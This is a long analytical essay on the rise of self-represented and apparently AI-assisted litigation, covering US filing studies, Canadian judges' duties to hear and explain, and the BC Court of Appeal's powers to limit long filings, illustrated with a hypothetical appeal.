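Shah and Levy's March 2026 paper, *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found much the same rise. Again excluding prisoners, the share of cases with a self-represented party on either side rose from a long-run average of about 11% to 16.8% in fiscal 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from plaintiffs. Cases with a self-represented plaintiff averaged 19,705 a year from 2015 to 2022 and reached 39,167 in 2025, while cases where only the defendant was self-represented fell from 4,650 to 3,896. In all but six states, the 2025 count exceeded the highest annual count before ChatGPT.

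Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, was used to check 1,600 complaints, 200 from each year. It flagged one of the 800 from 2019 to 2022. The share flagged rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026. Lawyers wrote some of the complaints, so the 18% is not a rate for people without lawyers.

Shah and Levy saw little change in how self-represented cases ended. Among those that finished within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% before ChatGPT and 63% after. This is consistent with Cohen-Sasson's less favourable result. If about a seventh of complaints are AI-written and courts dismiss those 7.5 percentage points more often, the overall dismissal rate rises by about one point.

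The third study, from November 2026, has the best design. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, compared ordinary civil cases with prisoners' petitions in the same 89 federal court districts. Prisoners presumably have much less access to chatbots, but a change in a court's fees or record-keeping should affect both groups. The researchers therefore measured how much more self-representation rose among people outside prison than among prisoners, a method called difference-in-differences. They used fiscal 2022, the last full fiscal year before ChatGPT, as the base year.

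By fiscal 2025, self-representation in non-prisoner cases had risen 6.6 percentage points relative to prisoner cases, or 5.7 points after adjusting for a gap between the two groups that was already narrowing slowly. The relative increase was negligible in 2023 and 1.5 points in 2024, so most of it came in fiscal 2025.

Prisoners are an imperfect comparison group. About 90% of them already represent themselves, which leaves little room for an increase from any cause. Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis on a scale that allows for this (log odds) and still found a large effect in 2025, though almost none in 2024. A more serious problem is that the comparison accounts for changes within the courts but not for events that mostly affect people outside prison, such as a recession, a wave of layoffs or a new consumer scam.

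Their results by type of case fit an AI explanation quite well. Self-representation rose most where the plaintiff has to write a complaint from scratch. Filings did not rise in California's small claims courts, where the form is one page long and lawyers generally cannot appear. Households' real spending on legal services was 12% above its pre-pandemic trend in 2025, which gives no sign that people were dropping their lawyers in large numbers. The extra cases may therefore come mainly from people who would not otherwise have sued.

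The researchers do not settle on a cause. All three work for micro1, a company that produces tests of legal AI, but the court results do not depend on those tests.

| | Cohen-Sasson | Shah and Levy | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-represented party counted | Plaintiff | Either side | Either side |
| Compared with | Trend before ChatGPT | Average for fiscal 2005–2022 | Prisoners' petitions, from fiscal 2022 |
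| Result | 11.33% to 16.94% | About 11% to 16.8% | Up 6.6 points relative to prisoners, 5.7 after adjustment |
| Evidence of AI use | Writing style of self-represented complaints | Commercial detector, all complaints | None, only the timing of ChatGPT's growth |

The similarity between 16.94% and 16.8% is partly a coincidence, because Cohen-Sasson's figure is an average for plaintiffs over almost three years, while Shah and Levy's covers either side in one year. The choice of base year also affects the measured change. Cases in which both sides had lawyers fell slightly in the long run but rose 21% between fiscal 2022 and 2025 in Zhang and colleagues' districts, because 2022 was a low year. The three studies are good evidence that the increase is real, but they all use the same federal court records, so they are not three independent confirmations that AI caused it.

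### Other possible causes

Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts, which supports American state courts, told Law360 Pulse that nobody has yet shown that AI is causing litigation "that otherwise would not have come to court". People now use AI to write all kinds of things, so a complaint written with AI is weak evidence of why someone sued.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* gives the most detailed account of the rival explanations. It argues that self-represented filings began to climb in 2021 as household debt and missed payments grew, and that people who are behind on their debts get sued and cannot afford a lawyer. It adds that these filings rose 42% between 2008 and 2012, around the last big recession, when there were no chatbots.

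Hardship probably accounts for some of the rise, but some of the evidence doesn't fit that explanation. People sued by creditors are defendants, and self-represented defendants became less common. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs whose court fee was waived because they could not pay it fell from 42% to 36% after ChatGPT's release, when hardship should have raised it. It is also uncertain how much self-representation rose around the last recession. Tashea puts the increase at nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013. Even a 42% increase would be well short of the recent growth of about 79%, from an average of 23,210 cases a year to 41,490.

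Georgetown Law's second explanation is stronger. In 2025 the Trump administration froze new work at the Justice Department's civil rights division, and the federal consumer protection agency dropped or scaled back 42 enforcement actions. People whom these agencies might have helped had to sue for themselves, and civil rights and consumer cases are among the types of case that grew. This cannot explain 2024, when the self-represented share had already risen from 11.4% to 14.5%. But it could explain a good part of 2025, which is a problem for Zhang and colleagues because nearly all of the effect they found appears that year.

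Georgetown Law also objects that AI detectors can wrongly flag people writing in a second language and that researchers had not tested them on legal documents. In Shah and Levy's test, the detector wrongly flagged only one of 800 older complaints. That result largely resolves the concern about false positives, but it does not show how much AI text the detector misses.

AI has very likely led some people to sue who otherwise would not have. Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager at Google, approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations about suing four universities that had rejected his son, and none would take the cases. He and his son drafted the complaints with AI in early 2025, and one has since partly survived a motion to dismiss. Law360 Pulse cites his case as an example of what AI makes possible, and it is hard to see how he would have sued without it. AI is the best single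 explanation for the American increase, given the timing, the types of case and the text of the complaints, but nobody has a credible estimate of how many of the extra cases it accounts for.

### Whether filings have become longer

None of the three American studies measured the length of filings. Cohen-Sasson counted citations per 1,000 words, a rate that can rise whether or not filings get longer. Shah told Law360 Pulse only that "maybe the cases themselves have more pages".

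The closest measurement is a count of docket entries. A docket is the court's running list of everything that happens in a case, including motions, replies, orders and hearing dates. Shah and Levy matched 46 million entries to cases in 54 of the 94 US federal districts and counted those from each case's first 180 days. Self-represented cases averaged 16.9 entries before ChatGPT and 23.3 in the second quarter of 2025, a rise of 38%. Because the number of self-represented cases also grew, their total entries in the average court rose 158%.

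This is fairly good evidence that each case now involves more steps. The growth was mostly in types of case where people often represented themselves even before ChatGPT, and entries per case hardly changed in the more specialised types. But a 400-page motion and a one-line scheduling order each count as one entry, and some of the new entries come from the judge or the other side. Entries per case also rose by 23% in cases with lawyers, so self-represented litigants are not the only cause. Despite the extra activity, self-represented cases took no longer to finish than before the pandemic.

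The evidence on the length of filings is only anecdotal. James Tyminski, an Ohio defence lawyer, described a self-represented opponent who filed five or six very long amended complaints, which he thinks she wrote with AI. The court struck out most of them and then dismissed her case, though Tyminski believed she would have recovered something with a lawyer. Canadian judges' testimony about length is therefore about as good as any evidence available from the United States. A court that receives documents electronically could settle the question by counting pages.

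### From American trial courts to a Canadian appeal court

The American figures cover people starting lawsuits. They have to write a complaint, which a chatbot can produce easily. A self-represented appellant in the BC Court of Appeal has already been through a case and has to identify an error in the decision. Shah and Levy separated cases that ask a court to review an earlier decision from those that begin a new dispute. Reviews made up 30% of the case types where self-representation had been rare and 6% of those where it had been common. The self-represented share rose sharply in the types where it had been common and barely moved in the others. If Canadian appeals follow the same pattern as American reviews, AI should have less effect on them than on the cases behind the headline numbers.

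A losing appellant in British Columbia may have to pay part of the winner's legal costs, while a losing plaintiff in the United States usually doesn't have to. This risk should discourage weak appeals, though litigants may give it little thought if a chatbot has assured them they will win.

Even so, self-represented civil appeals in British Columbia rose by about a third in 2025, roughly matching the American rise in self-represented cases that year. Some of the increase could be a delayed effect of more people representing themselves in the lower courts, since people who start a case without a lawyer often appeal without one. Data from the Supreme Court of British Columbia and the Provincial Court could show whether this happened, but neither court answered the magazine's survey.

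## Why judges must deal with what is filed, and the time it takes

Amy Salyzyn told Mach that when judges receive very lengthy material, "they have an obligation to receive and consider how to deal with" it. This obligation comes from their duties to hear both sides, treat people without lawyers fairly and give reasons for their decisions, which are much older than AI. A longer filing adds to all of this work, but much more to the reading than to the writing.

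### Hearing both sides

A judge who decides a case without considering one side's argument has acted unfairly, and a higher court can set the decision aside for that reason alone. This applies to bad arguments too, because nobody can tell that an argument is bad without looking at it. A judge can skim a passage that repeats an earlier one, or tell a litigant at a hearing to move on, but has to look far enough to be reasonably sure of not having missed a good point.

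In *Trial Lawyers Association of British Columbia v British Columbia* (2014), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the constitution protects access to the courts. The case began with a woman in a custody dispute who faced a fee of about $3,600 for a ten-day hearing, close to her family's monthly income. The court struck down British Columbia's hearing fees because they could stop people from bringing legitimate claims. It added that nobody has a constitutional right to bring a frivolous or vexatious case, and that measures to deter such cases may improve access to justice overall. Griffin's argument is very similar.

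*Hryniak v Mauldin*, decided the same year, gives judges some control over how much process a case gets. A group of American investors had sued Robert Hryniak over money that disappeared offshore, and an Ontario judge decided against him without a full trial. The Supreme Court upheld that result. It said that procedure should be proportionate to the dispute, and that a slow and expensive process can be unfair if ordinary people cannot afford to use it. A judge can rely on *Hryniak* to choose a shorter hearing or decide a simple point on paper, but must still understand the argument well enough to know that the shorter process is fair.

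### Helping the person without a lawyer

The Canadian Judicial Council (2006), a body of senior judges, issued a statement of principles on self-represented people "to foster equal access to justice and equal treatment under the law". Beverley McLachlin, then Chief Justice of Canada, said the council regarded the growing number of people representing themselves as "a serious matter". The principles were advisory, and their legal weight was uncertain for a decade.

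In *Pintea v Johns*, the Supreme Court of Canada (2017) endorsed the Canadian Judicial Council's principles on self-represented litigants. Valentin Pintea, who had no lawyer, was suing over a car accident in Alberta. A judge found him in contempt for missing case management meetings and ended his lawsuit. The judge relied on three orders to attend but had not considered whether Pintea actually knew about two of them. The Supreme Court restored his claim and cancelled the costs award against him.

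The endorsement is one sentence, beginning "We would add", and the court did not need it to decide the appeal. Lower courts have used it anyway. The National Self-Represented Litigants Project (2021) describes a later case in which a litigant named Ó Murchú conceded that his pleading broke the rules of court. The court cited *Pintea*, along with the principle that judges should not let procedural rules unjustly hinder a self-represented person's legal interests. This is a good reason not to dismiss Griffin's remarks merely because they look like obiter, although *Pintea* has the advantage of coming from a unanimous Supreme Court.

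The principle that matters most for AI-written filings is that self-represented people should not lose because of a "minor or easily rectified deficiency", as the Law Society of Alberta's *The Judicial Perspective and Your Duties to the Administration of Justice* puts it. A missing form or a wrong heading clearly qualifies, but it is harder to say whether 60 pages of mostly irrelevant argument does. If the one sound ground of appeal is on page 41, the judge has to read that far to find it. The litigant could fix the filing by deleting the rest, which would be easy for someone who knew what to delete.

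Judges also have to stay neutral. Mondaq's *Court considers duty to assist unrepresented litigants* summarises an Ontario case in which Justice Kristjanson said that judges must not act as a litigant's lawyer by giving advice, planning the case or raising arguments the litigant has not made. The litigant had asked for more time to file a claim, then decided to drop the action and start over by a quicker route. None of the defendants responded, so no opposing lawyer helped identify the issues. Kristjanson could still explain the process to him and make sure he had a fair chance to use it. By the same logic, a judge who finds five useful pages in a long AI-written argument can ask the litigant about them, but should not turn them into a better argument than the litigant made.

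This help takes time at a hearing too. The judge may have to explain what an appeal can decide, ask which complaint matters most and give the other side a chance to respond. Salyzyn told Mach that combative litigants add to the delay.

Litigants have responsibilities under the principles too. They should learn the relevant procedures and prepare their own cases, and judges have no obligation to assist someone who is abusive, frivolous or making no reasonable effort to prepare. The exception for lack of effort doesn't fit AI-assisted litigants very well. Someone who has spent three weeks working with a chatbot has made an effort, possibly more than many people did before, even if the result is useless to the court. A judge might still call the argument frivolous, but again only after reading enough of it to justify that.

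### How much a judge has to explain

Canadian law has never required judges to answer everything the parties raise, so Griffin's statement that they will not always have time to explain at length is less harsh than it sounds.

The leading case on judges explaining too little is *R v Sheppard* (2002). A Newfoundland judge convicted a carpenter of possessing two stolen windows worth $429. In a single sentence of reasons, the judge mentioned having considered the testimony, the burden of proof and the credibility of witnesses, then found him guilty. The Supreme Court agreed that he should have a new trial because nobody could tell how the judge had got from the evidence to the verdict, so an appeal court could not check the decision. The court also said that a judge's poor expression alone is not enough to overturn a decision.

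In *R v Walker* (2008), the Supreme Court of Canada said that a judge's reasons are sufficient if they respond to the live issues in the case and the parties' key arguments. *R v R.E.M.*, decided the same year, concerned a man convicted of three sexual offences after the complainant had testified to 11 incidents. The court said a judge must make clear what the decision is and why, but doesn't need to set out every finding along the way. Readers can fill in the rest from the evidence, the arguments and the course of the trial.

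In *F.H. v. McDougall* (2008), the Supreme Court of Canada applied the same approach to a civil claim for sexual assault brought by a former student at a residential school for Indigenous children against a supervisor. A judge's reasons are meant, among other things, to tell the losing party why they lost, let that party consider an appeal and satisfy the public that the court has done justice. Inadequate reasons are not a ground of appeal on their own.

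In *R.E.M.* and *McDougall*, the Supreme Court restored trial decisions that the British Columbia Court of Appeal had overturned. It did the same in *R v H.S.B.* TheCourt.ca's *When are a Trial Judge's Reasons Sufficient?* says the Court of Appeal had ordered a new trial in that case because of insufficient reasons, even though the defence had not argued the point. So in 2008, ten years before Griffin joined it, the Court of Appeal was demanding more explanation from trial judges than the law required.

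How much explanation a decision needs depends on the setting. The Nova Scotia Court of Appeal drew that principle from Supreme Court of Canada cases in a summary reproduced in Administrative Law Matters' *Why Give Reasons for Decisions?* (2012). A criminal conviction needs more explanation than a refusal to extend a deadline. The Supreme Court normally gives no reasons when it refuses leave to appeal. For tribunals, which have flagged many of the Canadian problems with AI material, the main authority is *Canada v Vavilov* (2019). Tribunals don't have to respond to every argument, but a court may find a decision unreasonable if the tribunal fails to deal seriously with a central one.

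Suppose the litigant who lost to the building contractor argues on appeal that the trial judge ignored an engineer's report. These are two possible answers:

- "I have reviewed the appellant's submissions and find no merit in them."
- "The appellant says the judge ignored the engineer's report. The judge discussed it at paragraph 40 and preferred the other expert's evidence, which she could properly do."

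The first could appear in any appeal and explains nothing, which is much the same defect as in the *Sheppard* reasons. The second is 27 words long and would probably be enough for this point, because the litigant can check it against paragraph 40. If the filing contains 30 other arguments that could not change the outcome, the justice can deal with them together, perhaps by saying that they concern the contractor's behaviour after the trial and do not bear on whether the judge erred.

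On this reading, Griffin is right that judges need not explain at length why an argument is baseless, but it would be wrong to take her statement as permission to give no explanation on a central point. Reasons that leave the losing party guessing why it lost would be inadequate, even if the judge was short of time. Nor would it be enough to say that an argument looks AI-generated, because a chatbot can produce a correct argument as well as a baseless one.

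Chatbot-written filings raise another difficulty, which did not arise in the 2008 cases. A lawyer usually signals the key arguments by putting them first and leaving out the weak ones. A chatbot can give 30 points equal space and the same confident tone, so the judge has to work out which ones are key before applying the rule about key arguments. Short reasons therefore save less time than they appear to. Writing the 27 words takes a minute, but the justice first has to find the complaint about the engineer's report, locate the relevant part of the trial judgment and confirm that nothing else in the filing changes the answer.

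### The time it takes to read 300 pages

AI-generated filings can be far longer than they should be. *Will AI Replace Lawyers?* (Lee, 2026) describes a 300-page skeleton argument produced with ChatGPT in a 2026 case in the Employment Appeal Tribunal, which hears appeals from employment tribunals in Great Britain. A skeleton argument is meant to be an outline that a judge can read before the hearing.

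At about 440 words a page, 300 pages comes to 132,000 words. Reading them once at 250 words a minute would take 8.8 hours, not including time to take notes or open any of the cases. Careful reading of legal argument is usually slower, although a judge who sees that the document repeats itself will speed up.

Checking the authorities could take far longer than the reading. In Cohen-Sasson's sample of American complaints, those that looked AI-written had a median of about six legal citations per 1,000 words. At that rate, a 132,000-word document would contain nearly 800. Spending five minutes on each, enough to find the case and look at the relevant paragraph, would take 66 hours. This is an upper estimate, because many citations would be repeats and a judge would never check them all. But it shows why a judge might give up on checking and deal only with the authorities that could affect the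 result.

At least three justices hear each appeal. If three justices each read the 300 pages once, they would spend more than 26 hours in total. The BC Court of Appeal heard 360 appeals in 2025 with the equivalent of roughly 19.5 full-time judges. With three justices on each appeal, that averages about 55 appeals per judge. Assuming 220 working days a year, each judge had around four days per appeal for everything, including reading, hearing, discussing and writing, and also had to do chambers work in that time. Reading one 300-page argument would take more than a quarter of those four days before the hearing began.

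The Court of Appeal limits the length of written arguments, so a document like this should not reach three justices in that form. Chambers material can still be very long. In 2025 the court's registrar, who manages its cases, changed the filing rules so that parties could submit chambers records of more than 300 pages electronically. But much of a record is evidence that the justice only needs to consult, so it is less of a burden than 300 pages of argument.

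A less extreme English case is probably closer to what judges usually see. The Law Gazette reports that a claimant known as CX asked an employment tribunal to reconsider the compensation it had awarded. CX sent four documents totalling 47 pages, including grounds for reconsideration, a skeleton argument and an overview. Employment Judge Annand thought AI had written them and found them long and highly repetitive. The judge refused the application because there was "no reasonable prospect of the judgment being revoked or varied".

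At the same reading speed and page density, 47 pages take about 83 minutes to read. Annand disposed of the application by applying a simple test, which is roughly what Griffin has in mind. But the judge based the refusal on the application's prospects. A judge who took AI-style repetition as a sign that CX had no case would have been badly wrong, because the tribunal had earlier upheld 21 of CX's complaints, including six of direct sex discrimination, and awarded £53,782.86.

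### What it costs the other side

The opponent usually has to read everything too. An appeal court might reject an argument without hearing from the respondent, but a respondent who leaves a point unanswered risks the judge finding merit in it. A careful lawyer therefore reads the whole filing, checks the main cases and prepares a reply. At an illustrative rate of $400 an hour, reading the 300-page argument once would cost the client about $3,500, not including the time to write the reply.

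The winner may recover part of this through a costs order, but rarely all of it, and the order is worth little if the loser has no money. The public pays for the judge's time, but a small business or former spouse on the other side must pay their own lawyer, and may settle because defending the case costs more than it is worth.

The burden can also fall on a respondent who has no lawyer. In roughly 33 of the civil appeals filed with the BC Court of Appeal in 2025, neither side had one. These respondents have to work out which parts of a long, official-looking document matter, without the training that lets a judge skim. Some will use chatbots to summarise and answer it, which saves them time but leaves the judge with two long documents.

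*Pintea* applies to these respondents as much as to the people suing them. Fairness to a self-represented appellant who wants every page considered can therefore conflict with fairness to a self-represented respondent who cannot cope with them. Griffin's argument about other people waiting for a judge tends to leave out this respondent, who bears more of the burden than any of them.

### People waiting for a hearing

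Alex Mok told Mach that Vancouver has too few judges for its daily chambers applications. He was describing the trial court, where hearings on interim disputes can determine whether a case moves forward. If the court doesn't reach an application, the parties have to come back another day, and their lawyers may have to prepare and bill twice.

One long filing could plausibly cause this. If four applications are scheduled for the same day and the first takes two hours longer than planned because a litigant wants to go through all of a chatbot's arguments, the last one may not go ahead. But the same thing happens if a lawyer underestimates the time or the court is one judge short. Mok named AI as only one possible factor and offered no figures.

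British employment tribunals have a much larger backlog, which their judges have linked to AI. Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims* reports that unresolved individual claims rose 55% to 64,000 in the year to March. Judges warned that AI was making submissions more numerous and complex. Around 70,000 claims were open by the end of June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026), which also notes that the judges called AI's contribution to complexity anecdotal.

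The evidence therefore does not fully support the headline blaming AI for the 39%. *Generative AI in the Employment Tribunal*, by the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, likewise attributes much of the growth in self-represented claims to chatbots, but it mentions that legal aid is unavailable in these tribunals and that one case in three already involved a self-represented litigant in 2023. The firm also says these litigants' documents are getting longer and quote statutes and case law at length. A backlog grows whenever claims arrive faster than judges resolve them, so more claims, longer documents or a shortage of judges could each cause one.

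### Staffing and AI at the Court of Appeal

The Court of Appeal publishes enough about its work to separate some of these causes. Its best measure of pressure, the number of pending cases per full-time judge, rose about 24% in 2025, from 45.4 to 56.4. The year's extra appeals can explain only part of that increase, because the total number of pending cases rose about 8%, from 1,022 to 1,100.

However, that is an increase of less than 8%, while the number of cases per judge rose by 24%. Dividing the pending cases by the court's ratios gives the equivalent of about 22.5 full-time judges in 2024 and 19.5 in 2025. With 22.5 judges, the 1,100 cases would have come to about 49 each. So around two thirds of the rise in cases per judge came from fewer judges, and a third from more cases. AI could account for part of that third at most, since some of the new appeals involved no AI and many would have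 gone ahead without it.

The calculation counts all appeals as equal, which they are not. Three other figures give some idea of whether the work in each case has changed:

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Civil appeals decided that involved a self-represented party | 49 of 272 (18%) | 78 of 279 (28%) |
| Written directions from the registrar to parties | About 200 | About 300 |
| Documents filed electronically | 17,347 | 18,588 |

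The first row gives some support to Griffin's concern. The judges decided only seven more civil appeals than in the previous year, but 29 more involved someone without a lawyer. If those appeals take longer, the workload grew faster than the number of appeals. The registrar also issued more directions, which is consistent with the court having to explain and correct more, though the court does not say who received them or why.

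Electronic filings, however, rose by only 7%, while new appeals rose by 21%. Although the filing figure omits documents sent by email or on paper, it is reasonable evidence that litigants did not suddenly file far more documents in each case in 2025. It does not show whether those documents got longer, because it counts a one-page form and a 500-page record equally.

Civil litigants also waited no longer overall in 2025 than in 2016. In 2025 an average civil appeal took 170 days to be ready for a hearing and another 120 days to reach one. The 2016 figures were 168 and 122, for the same total of 290 days. Once an appeal was ready, the wait for a hearing in 2025 was 17 days longer than in 2023 but still shorter than in 2020.

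Appeals against criminal convictions took an average of 461 days from filing to hearing in 2025, up from 364 in 2016. AI is unlikely to be the cause, because fewer criminal appeals involved self-represented litigants in 2025 than in 2016, and much of the extra time came before the appeals were ready to schedule. Shorter AI-written arguments in civil cases would probably do little to reduce this delay.

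These waiting times are for appeals that reached a hearing in 2025, and many of those began in 2024. Most of the appeals behind the 2025 increase will have reached a hearing in 2026, so the court's next annual report should show more clearly whether they are making other litigants wait longer.

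## Limits the Court of Appeal can place on any filing

The BC Court of Appeal already had several ways to shorten or stop a filing before Griffin's remarks, which created no new powers. These powers come from British Columbia's *Court of Appeal Act* (2021) and *Court of Appeal Rules* (2022), which both took effect in July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They apply whether a person or a chatbot wrote the document. Courthouse Libraries BC's *Amendment Tracker* (2026), which runs to April 2026, shows no changes to the rules on factums, case management or inactive appeals since they took effect.

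| Power | Who decides | Test | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowing a longer factum | A justice or the registrar | A convincing explanation of why the party needs the space | A justice can review the registrar. A justice's ruling at a case management conference is final within the court |
| Leave to appeal | One justice | Interests of justice, including the merits | Three justices can review a refusal but not a grant |
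| Summary dismissal | Three justices, after a justice or the registrar refers the appeal | Frivolous, vexatious or otherwise suitable for summary dismissal | Only the Supreme Court of Canada, with its leave |
| Inactive list | The registrar adds appeals; one justice can reactivate them | A missed deadline to add; interests of justice to reactivate | Three justices can review a refusal to reactivate |
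| Security for costs | One justice | Interests of justice | Three justices, or one justice if circumstances change materially |
| Vexatious litigant order | One justice or three | Habitual, persistent vexatious proceedings without reasonable cause | Three justices can review a single justice's order |

A party has seven days to ask three justices to vary a single justice's order. The three justices do not decide the matter from scratch. In *Parihar v. Royal Bank of Canada* (Harris, 2023), the court refused one such request because the single justice had not erred in law or principle or misconceived the facts.

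A hypothetical appeal illustrates what these powers could do about the filings Griffin described. A café owner who rents her premises refuses to pay a contractor for a bad renovation. After a four-day trial, a judge of the Supreme Court of British Columbia orders her to pay $90,000. The judge overlooks that both sides had cancelled $18,000 of the work in writing. She has no lawyer, so she asks a chatbot to write her appeal, and it produces a 90-page factum with 30 grounds. The ground about the $18,000 is on page 41, and the other 29 are hopeless.

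### Getting the appeal started

The leave requirement would not stop the imagined café owner, because she is appealing a final judgment. It applies mainly to procedural and interim orders, such as those about experts, adjournments, temporary family arrangements or costs alone. Parties sought leave in only 173 of the 766 civil appeals they filed with the BC Court of Appeal in 2025, so most appeals don't face this test.

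Where the test does apply, it can be quite useful against a sprawling appeal, because a justice who grants leave can limit the grounds. The merit requirement isn't especially strict. In *Gourlie v Eide*, a November 2026 case, a justice of the BC Court of Appeal thought the merits "not strong" but granted leave because the appeal was not frivolous and raised a point of practice about when a judge can award double costs. Screening can also use up court time. The appellant in *Gourlie* was late and applied for an extension without also applying for leave. That led to two chambers appearances, although both applications required a justice to assess the merits of the same appeal.

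Court fees provide another check, but only on people who can't pay them. Filing a notice of appeal cost $200 in March 2026. Under British Columbia's rules, a justice can waive fees that would cause undue hardship, but must first find that the appeal is neither bound to fail nor frivolous nor an abuse of process. If the café owner can pay the $200, nobody reviews her grounds at this stage. The waiver protects poor appellants, but it also subjects them to an early test of merit that others avoid.

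### Security for costs

The contractor could now ask for security, since he might win the appeal and never collect his costs. A justice can order an appellant to deposit money towards the costs of the appeal, the costs of the trial or the amount the trial judge awarded. (Governments are exempt when they appeal.)

In *Smith v Investors Group*, 2026 BCCA 475, the wrongful dismissal case mentioned earlier, Smith's former employer asked for $10,000 as security for the costs of his appeal, plus security for its trial costs. The justice held that Smith had to show that security for the appeal would not serve the interests of justice, and that he had failed to do so. The employer had applied promptly, Smith's appeal was weak, and his own evidence showed that he had few liquid assets. The justice ordered security for the appeal but postponed the request about trial costs, because they had not yet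 been assessed and the employer had not shown exceptional circumstances.

Smith's limited means counted against him. This makes sense for the employer, because an appellant with little money is the least likely to pay a costs order. But that appellant is also the least able to pay a deposit, so an order for security can end a good appeal as well as a bad one. If the appellant doesn't pay, a justice can dismiss the appeal as abandoned without deciding whether the trial judge was wrong.

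The imagined café owner is at real risk of an order for security because she owns no property. In *BM Management Holdings v Preciosa*, decided a week after *Smith*, a lack of real estate in British Columbia helped persuade a justice to order security. Her best protection is the strength of her appeal. If her response to the contractor's application opens with the point about the cancelled work, the justice can see that she may be right about $18,000. If it instead opens with ten chatbot-written pages on the contractor's character, the justice may reasonably conclude that the appeal is weak and order a deposit she can't afford.

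The court does moderate these orders. In *BM Management*, the respondent sought security for the judgment and the trial costs as well as the appeal costs. The justice refused the first two, partly because having to find a large sum less than a month before the appeal would have harmed the appellant, and set the security for the appeal costs below the amount requested. An appellant whose circumstances change materially can also ask a justice to vary the order. But someone with a sound appeal and no money may still not be heard. A justice has to recognise the sound point from a short application, and a long AI-written argument makes that harder.

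### The 30-page limit

A factum in the Court of Appeal is normally limited to 30 pages. The limit used to be in the rules and is now in the court's factum template, as the law firm Osler's *Legal writing* (2022) explains. The BC Court of Appeal warns that the registrar may refuse a document that doesn't follow its forms and instructions. The court's *Court of Appeal Forms & Completion Instructions* records that the spacing and footnote requirements were updated in December 2023, so filers can't get around the page limit by shrinking the line spacing.

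The registrar would therefore probably send back the café owner's 90 pages without a hearing, which takes less effort than using any of the court's other powers. At the reading speed used earlier for the 300-page argument, three justices who each read 30 pages instead of 90 would together save more than five hours, and the contractor's lawyer would save nearly two.

The café owner could ask for more than 30 pages, but she would need a convincing explanation. In *Equustek Solutions v Jack*, 2022 BCCA 194, the appellants wanted 82 pages to challenge the outcome of a 73-day trial with extensive technical evidence about whether one product copied another. Justice Hunter gave them 40. He wrote that a factum is an outline of the argument and that 30 pages is meant to be enough for a complex case. Osler adds that simpler appeals can, and probably should, use far fewer. The café owner's trial lasted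 four days, so she would have little chance of getting extra pages.

The exact length limit is partly a matter of judgment. In *Maughan v. University of British Columbia et al* (2008), an appellant without a lawyer asked the BC Court of Appeal to let them exceed the limit. Justice Chiasson acknowledged that choosing a length had been described as "somewhat arbitrary", and said the limit was meant to make the parties focus on the issues.

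The court also limits filings by large companies with experienced lawyers. Singh (2025), in *B.C. Court of Appeal caps opioid appeal factums at 195 pages*, describes 17 appeals in a class action against drug companies and distributors, including Johnson & Johnson. If every party had filed a factum of the ordinary length, the court would have received 595 pages. The appellants proposed 295 pages for their side and suggested filing longer factums first and letting the court cut them later. Registrar Timothy Outerbridge rejected that suggestion as inefficient. He allowed each side 195 pages and expected companies with similar interests to write jointly.

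The biggest recent example is *Richmond (City) v Cowichan Tribes*, 2026 BCCA 485, which the BC Court of Appeal released on 30 November 2026. The parties to eight complex appeals about Aboriginal rights and title wanted to file 2,335 pages across 29 factums, and the court allowed 1,790, a cut of 23%. It also told them to make reasonable efforts to agree on a statement of facts and to cooperate on common issues. At the same reading speed, the cut saves each justice about 16 hours but leaves more than 50.

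So the court also applies length limits to parties with lawyers, and it adjusts those limits to suit the case. The *Cowichan* factums will average about 62 pages, double the usual limit, because the court accepted that the issues needed the space. Setting that length took proposals from the parties and a written ruling, five days after another ruling on whether to hear the appeals together. That process is clearly worthwhile for 545 pages but not for an appellant who wants three extra pages, so it makes sense to let the registrar handle ordinary cases. A party who disagrees with the registrar can go to a justice, but according to the court, no justice reviewed any of the registrar's decisions in 2025.

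### Thirty pages of irrelevant argument

The café owner can meet a 30-page limit in about a minute by telling the chatbot to shorten the factum. A lawyer would drop most of the grounds, but the chatbot may well keep all 30 and give each a page, so the cancelled work gets the same space as the complaint about the contractor's character. The justices would then have a third as much to read, but only one of the 30 pages would be relevant.

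The court has other powers that deal with content, but somebody has to read the argument before using them. During case management, a justice can simplify the issues or isolate those that matter, which is probably what this appeal needs. In a 20-minute conversation, the justice might learn that the café owner's real complaint is about the $18,000. But the court usually waits for a missed deadline or a request from one of the parties, so it has no obvious reason to intervene when a neatly formatted factum arrives on time. A justice or the registrar held only 90 civil case management hearings in 2025.

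The contractor can apply to strike out part of the factum, but under British Columbia's rules, the court hears that application together with the appeal unless a justice or the registrar orders otherwise. By then his lawyer has read and answered the irrelevant grounds, and the justices have prepared for the hearing. Striking out those grounds then might shorten the hearing but would save almost no reading.

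Summary dismissal can come earlier. If a justice or the registrar thinks an appeal is frivolous, vexatious or otherwise suitable for summary dismissal, they can refer it to three justices, who can dismiss all or part of it. In theory, the court could dismiss the café owner's 29 bad grounds and keep the good one. But the three justices would first have to give her a chance to respond, and she could use a chatbot to write another long document. Hearing the appeal and rejecting the 29 grounds in a paragraph might be less work. Summary dismissal is better suited to an appeal with no arguable ground, where it can avoid a full hearing.

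The court can limit how long anyone speaks at the hearing. British Columbia's Act also lets it decide a matter in writing or without a hearing, and gives a single justice the same options in chambers. The court seems to use these options rarely. In 2025, it dealt with seven of 1,132 chambers applications in writing. Deciding repetitive applications in writing could save a good deal of courtroom time, but the judge would lose the chance to ask someone without a lawyer what the problem is, and that question could help the café owner more than the whole factum.

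### Missed deadlines

If the registrar refuses the 90-page version and the café owner doesn't replace it, her appeal never becomes ready for a hearing. The appeal goes on the inactive list a year after she filed her notice of appeal. The registrar can then accept almost nothing except an application to reactivate it, and the court treats it as abandoned after 180 days on the list. An appeal that is ready also goes on the list if nobody files a notice of hearing within 60 days.

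A justice deciding whether to reactivate an appeal considers the length of the delay, the reason for it and the merits of the appeal. In *Siwocha v Recochem*, a November 2026 case, the appellant's lawyer had been ill. The justice refused to reactivate the appeal because nobody had explained why another lawyer could not take over. The appeal was not bound to fail, but the record was too limited to assess its merits properly.

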